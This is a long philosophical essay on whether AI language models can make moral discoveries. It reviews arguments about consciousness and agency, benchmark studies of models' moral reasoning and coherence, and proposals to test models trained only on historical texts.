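A better test would use cases about which nobody had yet felt anything, so that the machine couldn't rely on human feelings. If an unfeeling machine repeatedly got such cases right, that would seriously challenge sentimentalists of the second kind. But its correct answers would be moral discoveries, so we can't settle the debate about sentimentalism first and then use the result to decide whether machines can make such discoveries. Finding emotion-like circuits wouldn't settle the debate either. It would suggest that moral judgement needs something with the *function* of emotion, but Véliz thinks that it also requires actually feeling pain.

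For people who still think moral knowledge requires consciousness, Bentham's Bulldog suggests building conscious machines and letting them do the moral thinking. The blogger notes that even people who tie consciousness to particular materials usually accept that the right kind of digital mind could be conscious. Véliz is less sure, and thinks feeling may require a living body with a heart that beats faster.

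Even if engineers can build a machine that feels, it would be hard to tell whether they had succeeded, because an unfeeling machine trained on human texts might also say that it was in pain. Consciousness alone would not be enough for Véliz, since a machine that was aware of shapes and sounds but had never felt pleasure or pain would be no better able to understand morality than a zombie. Builders would therefore have to make a machine that can suffer before they could consult it about whether suffering is bad. They might wrong the machine by making it, and they would have to decide whether to do so before it could advise them.

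### Does anything matter to a machine?

Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says the struggle is an instruction for the robot, not a reason, because the robot doesn't care about the person and doesn't know what aching arms feel like. Someone with practical judgement can see what matters in a particular situation and weigh it against whatever else matters. On this objection, a machine has no practical judgement because nothing matters to it.

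Véliz's 2021 claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it, has dated. Lazar describes asking Anthropic's model Claude to help with a study of how people get around unjust or absurd rules. Claude was reluctant and explained why, then was reassured when he answered its concerns. This is one researcher's anecdote, and Véliz could say that Lazar's words were just more input. But at some level they would also be input to a human colleague, so the difference has to lie in whether the reasons mattered to the listener rather than in whether they changed its behaviour.

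Semler reports a related argument by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser that nobody can program a machine to make moral judgements because nobody can write morality down as a set of rules. As Semler says, this is an objection to programming a machine with moral rules, so it doesn't apply to a machine that deliberates in some other way.

Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu, a doctoral candidate in philosophy, accepts that machines are not moral agents but argues that they can do without human practical judgement. Kant's ethics tests a maxim, the principle on which someone acts, by asking whether everyone could act on it. Critics often object that this ignores context, for example by requiring people to keep promises made under threat. Kantians reply that practical judgement accounts for context by picking out the facts that belong in the maxim. According to the University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality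 without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, Sanwoolu thinks that transformers, the type of network behind language models, play a similar role because their design makes them sensitive to context. She compares them to children who copy honest adults before they know what honesty is.

Sensitivity to context is not quite what a Kantian needs, though, because practical judgement is supposed to pick out the facts that *should* matter. A transformer learns which facts help to predict the text, and those may be different facts when most of the people who wrote the text are wrong. The 1700 machine would be extremely sensitive to whether a captive was a Christian, because the people who wrote its training text were. The maxim "I will sell people who are not Christians" takes account of context, and a slaveholder would have said it was exactly the right context.

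If machines can't make that distinction, they will rarely discover anything about questions that depend on it. This would limit what they find out, not just what they can take credit for. People had the same limit in 1700, when many of them had practical judgement and used it to run slave plantations.

### Agents, knowers and sources

Much of this debate is about whether machines can be moral *agents*, and its conclusions may not apply to moral knowledge. In 2004 Floridi and Sanders argued for a "mind-less morality", in which an artificial system can be a moral agent without having a mind. They hold that a system is accountable for a good or evil outcome if it is the source of the action that caused it, but that responsibility also requires the right intentions. Véliz objects that independence from human help doesn't make something an agent, since tornadoes have it too, and that calling machines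 accountable could let the people who build them escape blame. She mentions that Robert Sparrow describes autonomous weapons as choosing their own targets but denies that they are morally responsible.

None of this supports premise 5, because a system that can cause evil without a mind need not know that what it does is evil. But it doesn't weaken the premise much either, since something can be a source of knowledge without being responsible for anything. A very young child may notice that a game is unfair before anyone would hold them responsible for cheating.

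Gudmunsen argues that a moral agent need not be conscious, because people are good at recognizing moral agents even though they don't know whether anyone else is conscious. One could reply that people may well know that other humans are conscious, and that a concept can have conditions that are hard to check. Gudmunsen therefore restricts the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is uncertain. This answers the first reply better than the second. People could identify water long before they knew it contained hydrogen. Similarly, they might be good at recognizing moral agents, or knowers, by their behaviour, even if consciousness is part of what makes them so.

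In Gudmunsen's view, current machines are not moral agents even if moral agency doesn't require consciousness. A moral agent must be both responsive to moral reasons and autonomous, and artificial systems so far have not been both at once.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, raises a stronger objection, which improving the machines would not answer. When people talk with a language model, only the people judge whether an answer is correct and are accountable for it, and the answer counts as a reason only if they accept it as one. To make a claim, a speaker must be among others who can challenge the claim and hold the speaker to it, and a machine can't gain that position through good behaviour alone. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines that position.

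If an answer has no standing until someone takes it up, then the 1700 machine is not a knower, and even ten correct reasons in its memory are not yet knowledge of any kind. The same reasons in an unread book would count as knowledge, because a person wrote the book and can answer for it. Floridi's theory is less strict and requires only that the information and its account be correct and connected. If a machine finished its work at night and nobody read the answer until morning, the two views would differ on whether there was knowledge overnight and on when the discovery took place. On both views, a person knew something new once someone had read the answer, understood it and was prepared to defend it.

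Having a life in which reasons matter can also make them harder to recognize. Other people could blame a sugar planter in 1690, and he could feel guilt and change his ways, but he also had an income to protect. If a machine gave him a correct argument against slavery, he, not the machine, would have to choose between accepting it and keeping his income. He could come to know that slavery was wrong without finding out whether the machine knew it.

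## What do tests of current AI systems show?

Researchers can test how machines answer moral questions, even if philosophers never agree on whether machines understand morality. In these tests, language models have answered thousands of dilemmas, often as well as people or better. What these results show about moral knowledge depends on what the tests measure.

### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to give morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, the ability to give them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The 1700 machine performs well if it answers that buying a captive is wrong. It is competent only if it gives this answer because of what the sale does to the captive, and not because the question resembles one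 in a sermon it has read.

One good answer can't show which of these abilities a model has, because the model may be imitating moral reasoning without doing any. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. Ordinary tests don't solve it because, as one of them, the philosopher Joshua May, told UAB Reporter (2026), language models have more or less memorized the internet, including the standard moral test questions and experts' comments on them. Examiners therefore need questions that no model has seen, preferably ones that a model would get wrong by guessing what the examiner wants to hear. One example in the paper involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

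Examiners can also change one detail of a case at a time. Lying to one's spouse is more acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's answer should therefore change with the first detail but not the second. The format of the question shouldn't affect the answer either, but some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. May doubts that current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

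The popularity of an AI system's moral advice is at most evidence of performance. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) found that readers preferred GPT-4o's moral advice to that of the New York Times' ethics columnist. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones would presumably please readers at least as much. But the readers were judging how good the advice seemed to them, and Lazar points out that an answer's length and style often sway such judgements. Readers may also prefer the morally worse argument, as many in 1700 might have preferred an elegant defence of slavery to the Germantown petition against it.

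### Verdicts on tidy cases

Most researchers have tested performance. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethics of language models. In all but one, the researchers tested the models' verdicts. In 52 of the papers (75 per cent), they compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowdworkers or experts. In about half, they asked the models to justify their verdicts, and in 39 per cent they assessed how good the reasoning was. None of the researchers checked whether the verdicts really rested on the justifications, which one would need to know to tell competence from performance.

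Snoswell and colleagues object to the reference standards because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems. Combining their opinions doesn't help much, since different methods give different results and the combined view may contradict itself. They conclude that examiners can't establish moral ground truth except in extreme cases. A moral realist can agree, because a truth can exist even if no examiner has a list of the right answers.

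They also complain that the cases are too tidy. Someone has usually reduced a messy situation to a short paragraph of only the relevant details, which they compare to doing 99 per cent of the model's work for it. By their count, only one of the 69 papers has models pick out the moral facts themselves from a raw stream of information.

How well older models did depended on how tidily a case was presented. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people who were not experts in ethics. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a summary by Lazar's research group, GPT-4o did significantly better than the humans on four of five measures on standard cases. The researchers then wrote new cases that buried the important features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than the humans. The test was small, though,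 with only twelve cases in the dataset, according to Lazar.

Lazar's group has since run a larger test with 1,000 cases. The group added irrelevant details, chat transcripts and other distractions, and the models still picked out nearly the same moral features as before. Lazar thinks models may now have mastered this skill, at least for short texts, but admits the test may be too easy. A very small model failed it badly, though, so the test isn't so easy that any model would pass.

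### Two scores on one benchmark

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to grade models' reasoning as well as their verdicts. Philosophers wrote 10 to 30 scoring criteria for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas and weighted each criterion by importance. A model writes a moral analysis of each dilemma, and an automated judge checks the analysis against each criterion. Lazar reports that the best models scored around 60–70 per cent.

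Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, instead gave models the philosophers' task of writing scoring criteria, using 100 of the dilemmas. They measured how much of the content of the philosophers' criteria also appeared in the models' criteria. The best three models included between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of it. The table compares these figures with the scores for the same models' analyses of the same cases, and adds two much smaller models.

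| Model | Score for its own analysis (%) | Philosophers' criteria that its own criteria captured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |

The two columns don't contradict each other, because an analysis is selective, while a list of criteria is meant to be thorough. Suppose a doctor asks whether to tell a dying patient that a treatment has failed. A good answer might concentrate on honesty and the patient's wishes and never mention the nurses, who will have to keep up the pretence if the doctor lies. Someone listing everything a good answer could mention would be more likely to include them. So the omission of a point from an analysis is not evidence that its author couldn't have thought of it.

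The philosophers' criteria were also harder to meet than they needed to be. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs in which a philosopher's criterion and a model's criterion made the same or nearly the same point. The same analyses met the philosopher's version 81.4 per cent of the time and the model's version 89.4 per cent of the time. Philosophers tended to put two demands into one criterion, for example that a solution be both suitable and humane. No philosopher took the test that the models took, so nobody knows whether 70 per cent is a poor score or better than most philosophers would get.

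Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44 per cent of criteria that broke the benchmark's own rule against being too specific, and had another model check the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. More general criteria are easier to meet, and models had rewritten a test for models, so the rise is less impressive than it sounds. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the new version hardly distinguishes between them.

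The small models' scores in the table raise a similar doubt about the main result. LLaMA 3.1 8B captured almost as many of the philosophers' points as GPT-5.4, although its analyses were much worse. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge but fail to use it in their analyses. Another explanation is that a long list of standard concerns, such as honesty, harm and consent, will cover much of what matters in most dilemmas, whoever writes it. The capture score counts the philosophers' points that appear on a model's list and deducts nothing for needless additions.

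The study shows that models can identify most of the considerations that philosophers think are relevant. On Alison Hills's account, understanding also requires drawing the right conclusion from those considerations, in both new and familiar cases. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method can't properly test whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasons.

### Do the reasons match the verdicts?

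To study how models' reasons relate to their choices, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, such as whether a man named Heinz may steal a drug to save his dying wife. They collected more than 600 answers, which other models sorted into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At stage 1 people try to avoid punishment, at stage 4 they follow the rules of society, and at stage 6 they appeal to universal principles. About half of people's answers are typically at stage 4 and about a fifth at stages 5 and 6. Of the models' answers, 86 per cent were at stages 5 and 6, and this share hardly varied with the dilemma or the prompt.

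Kasat and colleagues suspect that models have learned to talk like mature moral reasoners without becoming mature, which they call "moral ventriloquism". The high scores alone are weak evidence of this. A human moral philosopher would probably also appeal to principles in all six dilemmas, and there is no obvious reason why a machine should develop in the same order as a child. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument may be circular, because training rewards models for talking about rights and dignity, and Kohlberg's highest stages consist of this kind of talk.

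They also found, more worryingly, that some models gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choosing actions that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. The gap was largest in middle-sized models and smallest in large ones trained to reason. If a model's choice conflicts with its stated principles, the choice can't be based on those principles. But stages are an awkward way to measure this, because Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, not their choices. Someone at stage 6 could argue for or against stealing the drug.

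A September 2026 test avoids this problem by making models defend whatever verdict they reach. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model reasons about the dilemma, gives a verdict and justifies it.
2. A judge model identifies the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences, and turns the standard objections to that type into questions about the case.
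3. The first model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models grade whether its claims are reasonable to believe, whether they bear on the conclusion, and whether together they give enough reason to accept it.

Only 18.2 per cent of the defences failed on any criterion, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two thirds of the failures. GPT-5.4 failed 1 per cent of the time. The models rarely contradicted themselves or gave up their arguments. The weaker defences mostly contained more hedging, which isn't always a fault, since a good objection should make a person less sure. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that, for these dilemmas, the results disprove the strong version of the facsimile hypothesis, according to which imitation would fail as soon as someone questioned the individual steps of an argument.

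This is relevant to premise 4, which requires a machine to hold correct answers to questions about how and why a moral claim is true. Models can evidently keep answering such questions sensibly. But the judges graded how well the answers supported the verdict, not whether the verdict was correct, and someone can argue well for a verdict they don't believe.

The study also compared each model's reasoning before its verdict with the justification it gave afterwards. On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model whose reasoning was available used one type of argument to reach its verdict and another to justify it. Arguments from consequences were more common in the justifications, at about 16 per cent compared with 8 per cent in the earlier reasoning. For example, a model might decide against a lie because it would betray a friend's trust, then tell the user that the friend would probably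 find out. Both reasons may be good, and people do this too, but we can't treat a model's justification as a record of how it reached its verdict. The earlier reasoning may not be a full record either. For two of the models, Henselmans and colleagues had only a summary of it produced by the developer's system.

### Training a model to argue well

Bentham's Bulldog hopes that developers can lead machines towards moral truth by rewarding good philosophical reasoning. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried something similar on a small scale. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that in each one nobody could fulfil both duties. For each prompt, a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments from the ethical theory the prompt specified. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded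 those the model judged better.

The model judged arguments fairly well. When its preference did not depend on which argument came first, it agreed with people's preferences 78.5 per cent of the time. Training also made it more decisive. Swapping the order of the two options in ambiguous dilemmas changed its verdict 6.6 per cent of the time after training, down from 14.3 per cent, and it used words like "must" and "should" more often.

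The model's moral judgement did not improve after training. One benchmark describes everyday conflicts twice, once from each side's viewpoint. The model's answers favoured the narrator both times in 45.3 per cent of cases before training and 44.0 per cent afterwards, so both people in a dispute could be told that the other was to blame. Its answers accepted the assumptions in users' questions somewhat more often than before. Its accuracy on a test of identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent.

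De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will rely on the most readily available premise, usually the user's. If a slaveholder asked such a model how to deal with an "ungrateful" runaway, it might give firm and consistent advice without questioning whether he had any right to own people.

The researchers tested one small model and ran each version of the training only once. Bentham's Bulldog proposes having human philosophers grade the first generation, whereas this model graded itself from the start. A larger model with better judges might do better.

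### Do their preferences fit together?

If someone prefers one outcome to another, they should still prefer it after it gets better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences meet this standard. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, where each statement describes a better outcome than the one before. To give an invented example, a ladder might start with a prisoner getting a slightly bigger cell and end with the prisoner going free. They paired every statement with 30 fixed alternatives, such as a town getting a new park, and asked the model to choose 20 times for each pair.

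Let p₁ to p₇ be the shares of those choices in which the model picks each step over the same alternative. The preferences pass if

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

Each model produces 3,000 such sequences, one for each pairing of the 100 ladders with the 30 alternatives. Its score is the percentage that pass, so a higher score means more coherence, although Lazar's essay on the research describes the score as the proportion of violations.

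GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 per cent when it answered at once and 58.6 per cent when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher, at 54.1 and 74.3 per cent. According to Lazar, the best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, while GLM 4.5 Base, trained only to predict text, scored 10 per cent. Further training and time to reason both seem to make models' preferences more coherent, but greater size doesn't reliably do so.

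A sequence fails the test if it drops at a single step, even from 0.50 to 0.48. But a model that always picks the park, even over the prisoner's freedom, still passes because it produces seven zeros. Many of the failures probably still reflect real incoherence, because the models could order the steps of a ladder correctly about 97 per cent of the time when they compared them with one another.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) examined whether models reason consistently across ethical schools of thought and found contradiction rates from near zero to 78 per cent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a test that sets seven moral principles against one another in all 21 possible pairs. If a model puts fairness before loyalty and loyalty before authority, but authority before fairness, it has no ranking of the three. The paper recommends checking whether a model has a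 ranking before comparing that ranking with people's.

Incoherence would make it harder to credit a model with knowing a moral truth. If a model condemns the sale of a captive but approves of a crueller version of the same sale, its verdict can't depend on the cruelty as a competent judgement would. The method of reflective equilibrium is supposed to repair such conflicts, and models do better with time to reason, which suggests that they can repair some of them. But the ladders in this study include non-moral statements as well as moral ones, so its scores are at best indirect evidence about moral judgement.

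### Could any of these tests detect a discovery?

Suppose scholars in 1700 had built their own version of MoReBench. They write ten equally weighted criteria for answers to the question of whether a merchant may buy a prisoner of war, such as whether the war was just, whether the bill of sale is valid and whether the buyer will have the prisoner baptized. One machine discusses all ten points, approves the purchase and scores 100 per cent. A second machine discusses four of them and adds that nobody can own a person. It scores 40 per cent, because none of the criteria gives credit for the added point.

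The same is true of any test of this kind. Let K be the set of considerations in the criteria, R the set of considerations in the answer, and w the total weight of a set. Then

score = w(R ∩ K) / w(K).

A consideration that nobody has thought of is not in K, so adding it to an answer earns no points. It could even lower the score, because MoReBench also has negatively weighted criteria for things an answer should avoid. For example, the scholars of 1700 might well have deducted points for encouraging slaves to run away.

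A test that compares verdicts with a reference standard would mark a newly discovered moral truth as an error. Most of the tests in the survey work this way, as did the test of Delphi. Snoswell and colleagues prefer to ask whether a verdict falls within an acceptable range. That is fairer when reasonable people disagree, but whoever sets the range could still exclude a new moral truth.

Tests of coherence depend less on the examiner's moral views. They can show that a model's judgements don't fit together, but like reflective equilibrium, they miss mistaken judgements that do. The procedure of Henselmans and colleagues is more promising because it doesn't favour any moral position, so a model could do well with an argument that nobody had made. However, a model could also do well with a clever argument for a false conclusion. The judges also have to decide which claims are reasonable to believe,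 so they might reject a new moral claim just because it was unfamiliar.

Low scores also don't prove that models can't make moral discoveries. OpenAI's agents failed on most of the open mathematical problems they received but still made discoveries. Similarly, a model that often contradicted itself about ethics might be right about something everyone else had missed, though it would be hard to tell which of its claims that was.

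Zhu and Lazar's study comes closest to measuring novelty, because they also counted considerations that only one side included. They compared the philosophers' criteria with those of 11 models on the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most points that the models lacked. Even on these dilemmas, they counted 5,748 considerations that only a model had included (about five per model per dilemma) and 2,542 that only a philosopher had (about two per model per dilemma).

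Considerations missing from the philosophers' lists are not necessarily new to philosophy. Philosophers have written about dignity for centuries, for example, yet the models brought up respect for dignity 50 times where the philosophers had not. The philosophers did so 4 times where the models had not. A philosopher who writes at most 30 criteria for a case has to leave something out. Nearly half of the models' additions were about how to think or frame an answer, such as separating facts from assumptions, and Zhu and Lazar concede that some of this may not count as moral content.

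One of the 5,748 might still be a moral consideration that nobody had ever raised. The study wasn't designed to test this, since it compared each model's list only with the philosophers' list for the same dilemma. To find one, someone would have to search what people have written elsewhere and then work out whether the point was correct.

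## What evidence would show that a machine had made a moral discovery?

To show that a machine had made a moral discovery, evidence would have to establish that its conclusion was new and true, and that the machine hadn't simply been lucky. A new moral truth wouldn't be in an answer key, so the evidence has to be indirect. It could come from machines that have read only old texts, from agreement between separately built machines, from a machine's record on questions that people can check, from people who follow its argument, or from the way it produced its answer.

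### Training on dated texts

Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, has proposed an "Einstein Test". Developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). The case of the 1700 machine is a moral version of this test, with the wrongness of slavery in place of general relativity.

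Evans's *Vintage Large Language Models* describes the similar idea of training a model on texts up to 1600 or 1989 to see whether it can reinvent Newton's laws or the web. Several teams have since built models of this kind. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) asked five of them about events before their cutoff dates. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right year and some other accurate information.

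| Model | Cutoff date | Parameters (billions) | Earlier events it recalled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 | 0.2 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 34.5 |

None of these models could stand in for the 1700 machine. TypewriterLM, which Luo and colleagues built, was trained on texts from 1700 onward, most of them from the nineteenth century. Evans estimates that a model might need 50 trillion words. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the surviving texts from before 1700 would provide far fewer.

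Slavery is also a poor test for a model whose training data ends in 1913 or 1930, because that data contains a lot of abolitionist writing. Other questions work better. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie and the modern model GPT-5.5 complete twelve sentences on topics such as married women's paid work, capital punishment and interracial marriage. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. For example, talkie wrote that interracial marriage is unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

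We would expect this from a machine that has learned the views of the writers whose work it was trained on. It is only weak evidence against the idea that any system trained on enough text will overcome the prejudices of its time, because Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested questions, including some on which opinion has since changed a great deal. They also asked for a one-word judgement and a reason of at most twelve words, which left no room to work anything out.

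Some people who chatted with talkie during the study noticed that it endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups. The Germantown petitioners based their argument on a similar conflict, between supporting liberty of conscience and allowing slavery. A better experiment would be to ask a model hundreds of times to resolve the conflict at length, and record whether it gave up the general principle or the judgements about groups. Talkie may not be capable enough for this. When its developers tested whether it could learn to write computer programs from examples, its only correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples.

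The evidence for a moral discovery would be convincing if a model argued its way to a moral conclusion that was not in its archive and kept to it when someone raised objections. If a much more capable model had plenty of time to reason and still repeated the opinions of its period, that would be evidence against machine moral discovery, at least from that archive.

Researchers could also estimate how new a moral claim is to a model. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured how many bits per byte their model needs to encode short descriptions of historical events. A higher figure means the text was less predictable to the model. The figure rises for events after the model's 1930 training cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Applying the same measure to a moral argument, such as one for the equality of the sexes, would give some idea of whether the training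 text already pointed toward its conclusion. It would not show whether the argument was good, since nonsense also takes many bits to encode.

### Leaks, dissenters and hindsight

Later texts get into these archives easily. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its training texts are supposed to end in 1930. TypewriterLM can give some information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this leak to library records that date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of old journals were included by mistake.

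Such leaks are rare. Even by a lenient standard, at most 0.9 per cent of later events turned up in the answers of any model Luo and colleagues tested. But they were looking for events, which are easy to recognize as leaks because they can be dated. They acknowledge that later social values are hard to detect. If TypewriterLM concluded that the law should treat all races alike, the conclusion might have come from reasoning or from training text about the Civil Rights Act.

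Modern values can also enter after the model has been trained on its archive. Levine and colleagues used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge how well talkie followed instructions, and rewarded the answers it preferred. After this training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in bulleted lists, like a modern chatbot. If a judge model can pass on its formatting preferences, it might also pass on some of its ethics. Luo and colleagues took more care to avoid this, building their training answers almost entirely from words in the historical passages.

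Telling a current model to pretend that the year is 1700 doesn't solve the problem, although it would be much easier. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that such models may apply present norms to the past however carefully someone prompts them.

Even a correctly dated archive is not a fair sample of its time. Evans points out that later values affect which old texts survive, because people keep what they care about. Later readers who hated slavery had more reason to preserve and digitize Gregory of Nyssa's homily against it than a forgettable sermon defending it. Yakura and colleagues add that people who could write and publish are overrepresented. The researchers therefore treat talkie's answers as an extension of the surviving texts, not as the opinions of people in 1930. So a model that disagrees with most people of its period may only be repeating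 views that are overrepresented in its archive.

Researchers could test how much early dissenters matter by comparing a machine trained on the whole archive with one trained on the archive without the dissenters. If only the first machine condemned slavery, it was probably repeating the dissenters. Removing them would be laborious, because other writers quote them, answer them and borrow their arguments without credit.

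Leaks and dissenters matter because they give a machine that can't discover anything another way to produce the right answer. Suppose researchers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the 1700 machine is capable of moral discovery. If it is, it will condemn slavery with probability 0.8. If it isn't, it may still do so with probability 0.3 by copying a dissenter or a leaked text. When it condemns slavery, the probability that it is capable of discovery rises to

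0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.23.

If cleaning the archive reduces from 0.3 to 0.05 the chance that the machine would give this answer without having made a discovery, the same answer raises the probability of a discovery to 0.64, because there are fewer other explanations for it.

Whether a model's answer counts as a moral discovery also depends on who is judging it. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth hope that models trained only on text from before a strict cutoff date will reproduce the moral judgements of their period. If such a model rejected those judgements, it would look faulty to its builders, who would suspect that later text had leaked into the training data and try to remove it. Someone looking for moral discoveries might count the same answer as one.

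Hassabis's test avoids much of this, because physicists have evidence for general relativity besides their own agreement. The theory predicts how far the Sun bends starlight, and astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919. Examiners in a moral test have only their own considered judgement to go by. If the test rewards agreement with people today, it may measure how well a machine predicts opinion.

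Control questions could help to distinguish a machine that finds moral truths from one that only predicts opinion. In the early twentieth century, many educated people came to believe that the state should sterilize people they considered unfit. A machine whose training data ended in 1880 might foresee both this change and the growing support for women's right to vote if it could predict opinion. If it could find moral truths, it should accept votes for women and reject forced sterilization. Examiners would still rely on their own view of which changes were improvements, but they would no longer give the machine credit for every change it foresaw.

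A successful test would show only that a machine had rediscovered a moral truth people already knew. But if a method repeatedly led machines to such truths using only texts from before people recognized them, people would have some reason to take the method seriously when it led a machine from today's texts to a conclusion they didn't share.

### Agreement among separately built machines

If several machines reach the same unfamiliar conclusion, it is less likely to be an accident, but how much less likely depends almost entirely on whether they reached it independently.

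Suppose people think there is a 20 per cent chance that it is always wrong to erase one's memories of the dead. They ask ten machines, each of which is 70 per cent reliable either way, meaning that it accepts a true moral claim with probability 0.7 and a false one with probability 0.3. All ten say that it is always wrong. If they are independent, each answer multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3. The odds start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and become

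0.25 × (0.7/0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 1,196,

which is a probability of over 99.9 per cent. If all ten machines copied their answer from one source that is itself 70 per cent reliable, only the first answer counts. The odds are 0.25 × 0.7/0.3, or about 0.58, and the probability is about 37 per cent.

People will seldom know which of these situations they are in, and even a small doubt about the machines' independence greatly lowers the probability that the claim is true. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the ten machines have a common source and a 90 per cent chance that they are independent, that probability is only about 44 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of a common source, it is about 74 per cent. The doubt matters this much because ten independent machines of this quality would rarely be unanimous. Even if the claim were true, they would all accept it less than 3 per cent of the time, so their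 unanimity is evidence of a common source as well as of truth.

The doubt is realistic for current systems. Levine and colleagues note that modern models are closely related because all of them learned from the web, either directly or through the output of other models. The historical models overlap too. About 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's text comes from Harvard Library's collections, and the makers of both GPT-1900 and talkie used modern models in the later stages of training.

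Machines could be made more independent of one another. Evans suggests training one model only on old Western texts and another only on old Chinese texts, since most scholars in either place had never seen books from the other. Such projects no longer have to be in English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on Polish texts from before 1918. Models trained on different archives could still share any moral error that all humans make.

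Agreement among machines is stronger evidence of a moral discovery when it contradicts the texts they were trained on, as it would if machines trained on texts from different slaveholding societies all condemned slavery. The machines' reasons matter too. Suppose ten machines object to erasing memories, five because it harms the dead and five because the living would be deceiving themselves, though the dead can't be harmed. These explanations contradict each other, so at least five of the machines are wrong about why erasing memories is objectionable.

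Lasting disagreement among the machines would count against at least some of their claims to moral discovery. It would count against all of those claims if it continued after the machines had exchanged arguments and agreed on the facts, and if nothing about how they were built explained it. People would then have no reason to credit one machine over the others, even if one had made a discovery.

### A record on questions people can check

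Carl Shulman proposes finding out which ways of reasoning work where people can check the results, then using them where people can't. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would build several very capable machines with different "epistemic constitutions", or general policies for forming beliefs. The machines might differ in how heavily they rely on intuitions, whether they trust intuitions about particular cases or about general principles, and whether they prefer simple theories or more complicated ones that fit the data better. They would then compete on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and people would ask the winners moral questions.

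One advantage of the plan is that people can run the competition without knowing any ethics. The 1700 machine's owner could accept slavery and still judge fairly whether the machine had predicted the next comet.

The main objection is that success at forecasting may not carry over to ethics. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reasoning about checkable subjects may mostly be a matter of finding simple theories that fit the data, and that ethics may also require the right starting intuitions. Suppose two machines predict the sugar harvest and the number of deaths on the next voyage equally well. One starts from the premise that everyone's interests count equally, and the other from the premise that Christians' interests count double. A forecasting competition cannot show which of them is right about how much each person's interests count.

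The blogger answers that a very capable machine may be free of some human biases, such as scope insensitivity. This would help with questions where such a bias misleads people. It would help less with slavery, because a planter who could fully picture ten thousand captives might still have thought he was entitled to own them.

Researchers could use dated models to partly test whether success in science transfers to ethics. They could build thirty machines whose training data ends in 1700, give them different epistemic constitutions, and score each on later scientific discoveries and on moral conclusions about which the examiners are very confident. If the machines that scored best on science also scored best on morality, that would support Shulman's plan. If the scores were unrelated, the plan would lose most of its appeal.

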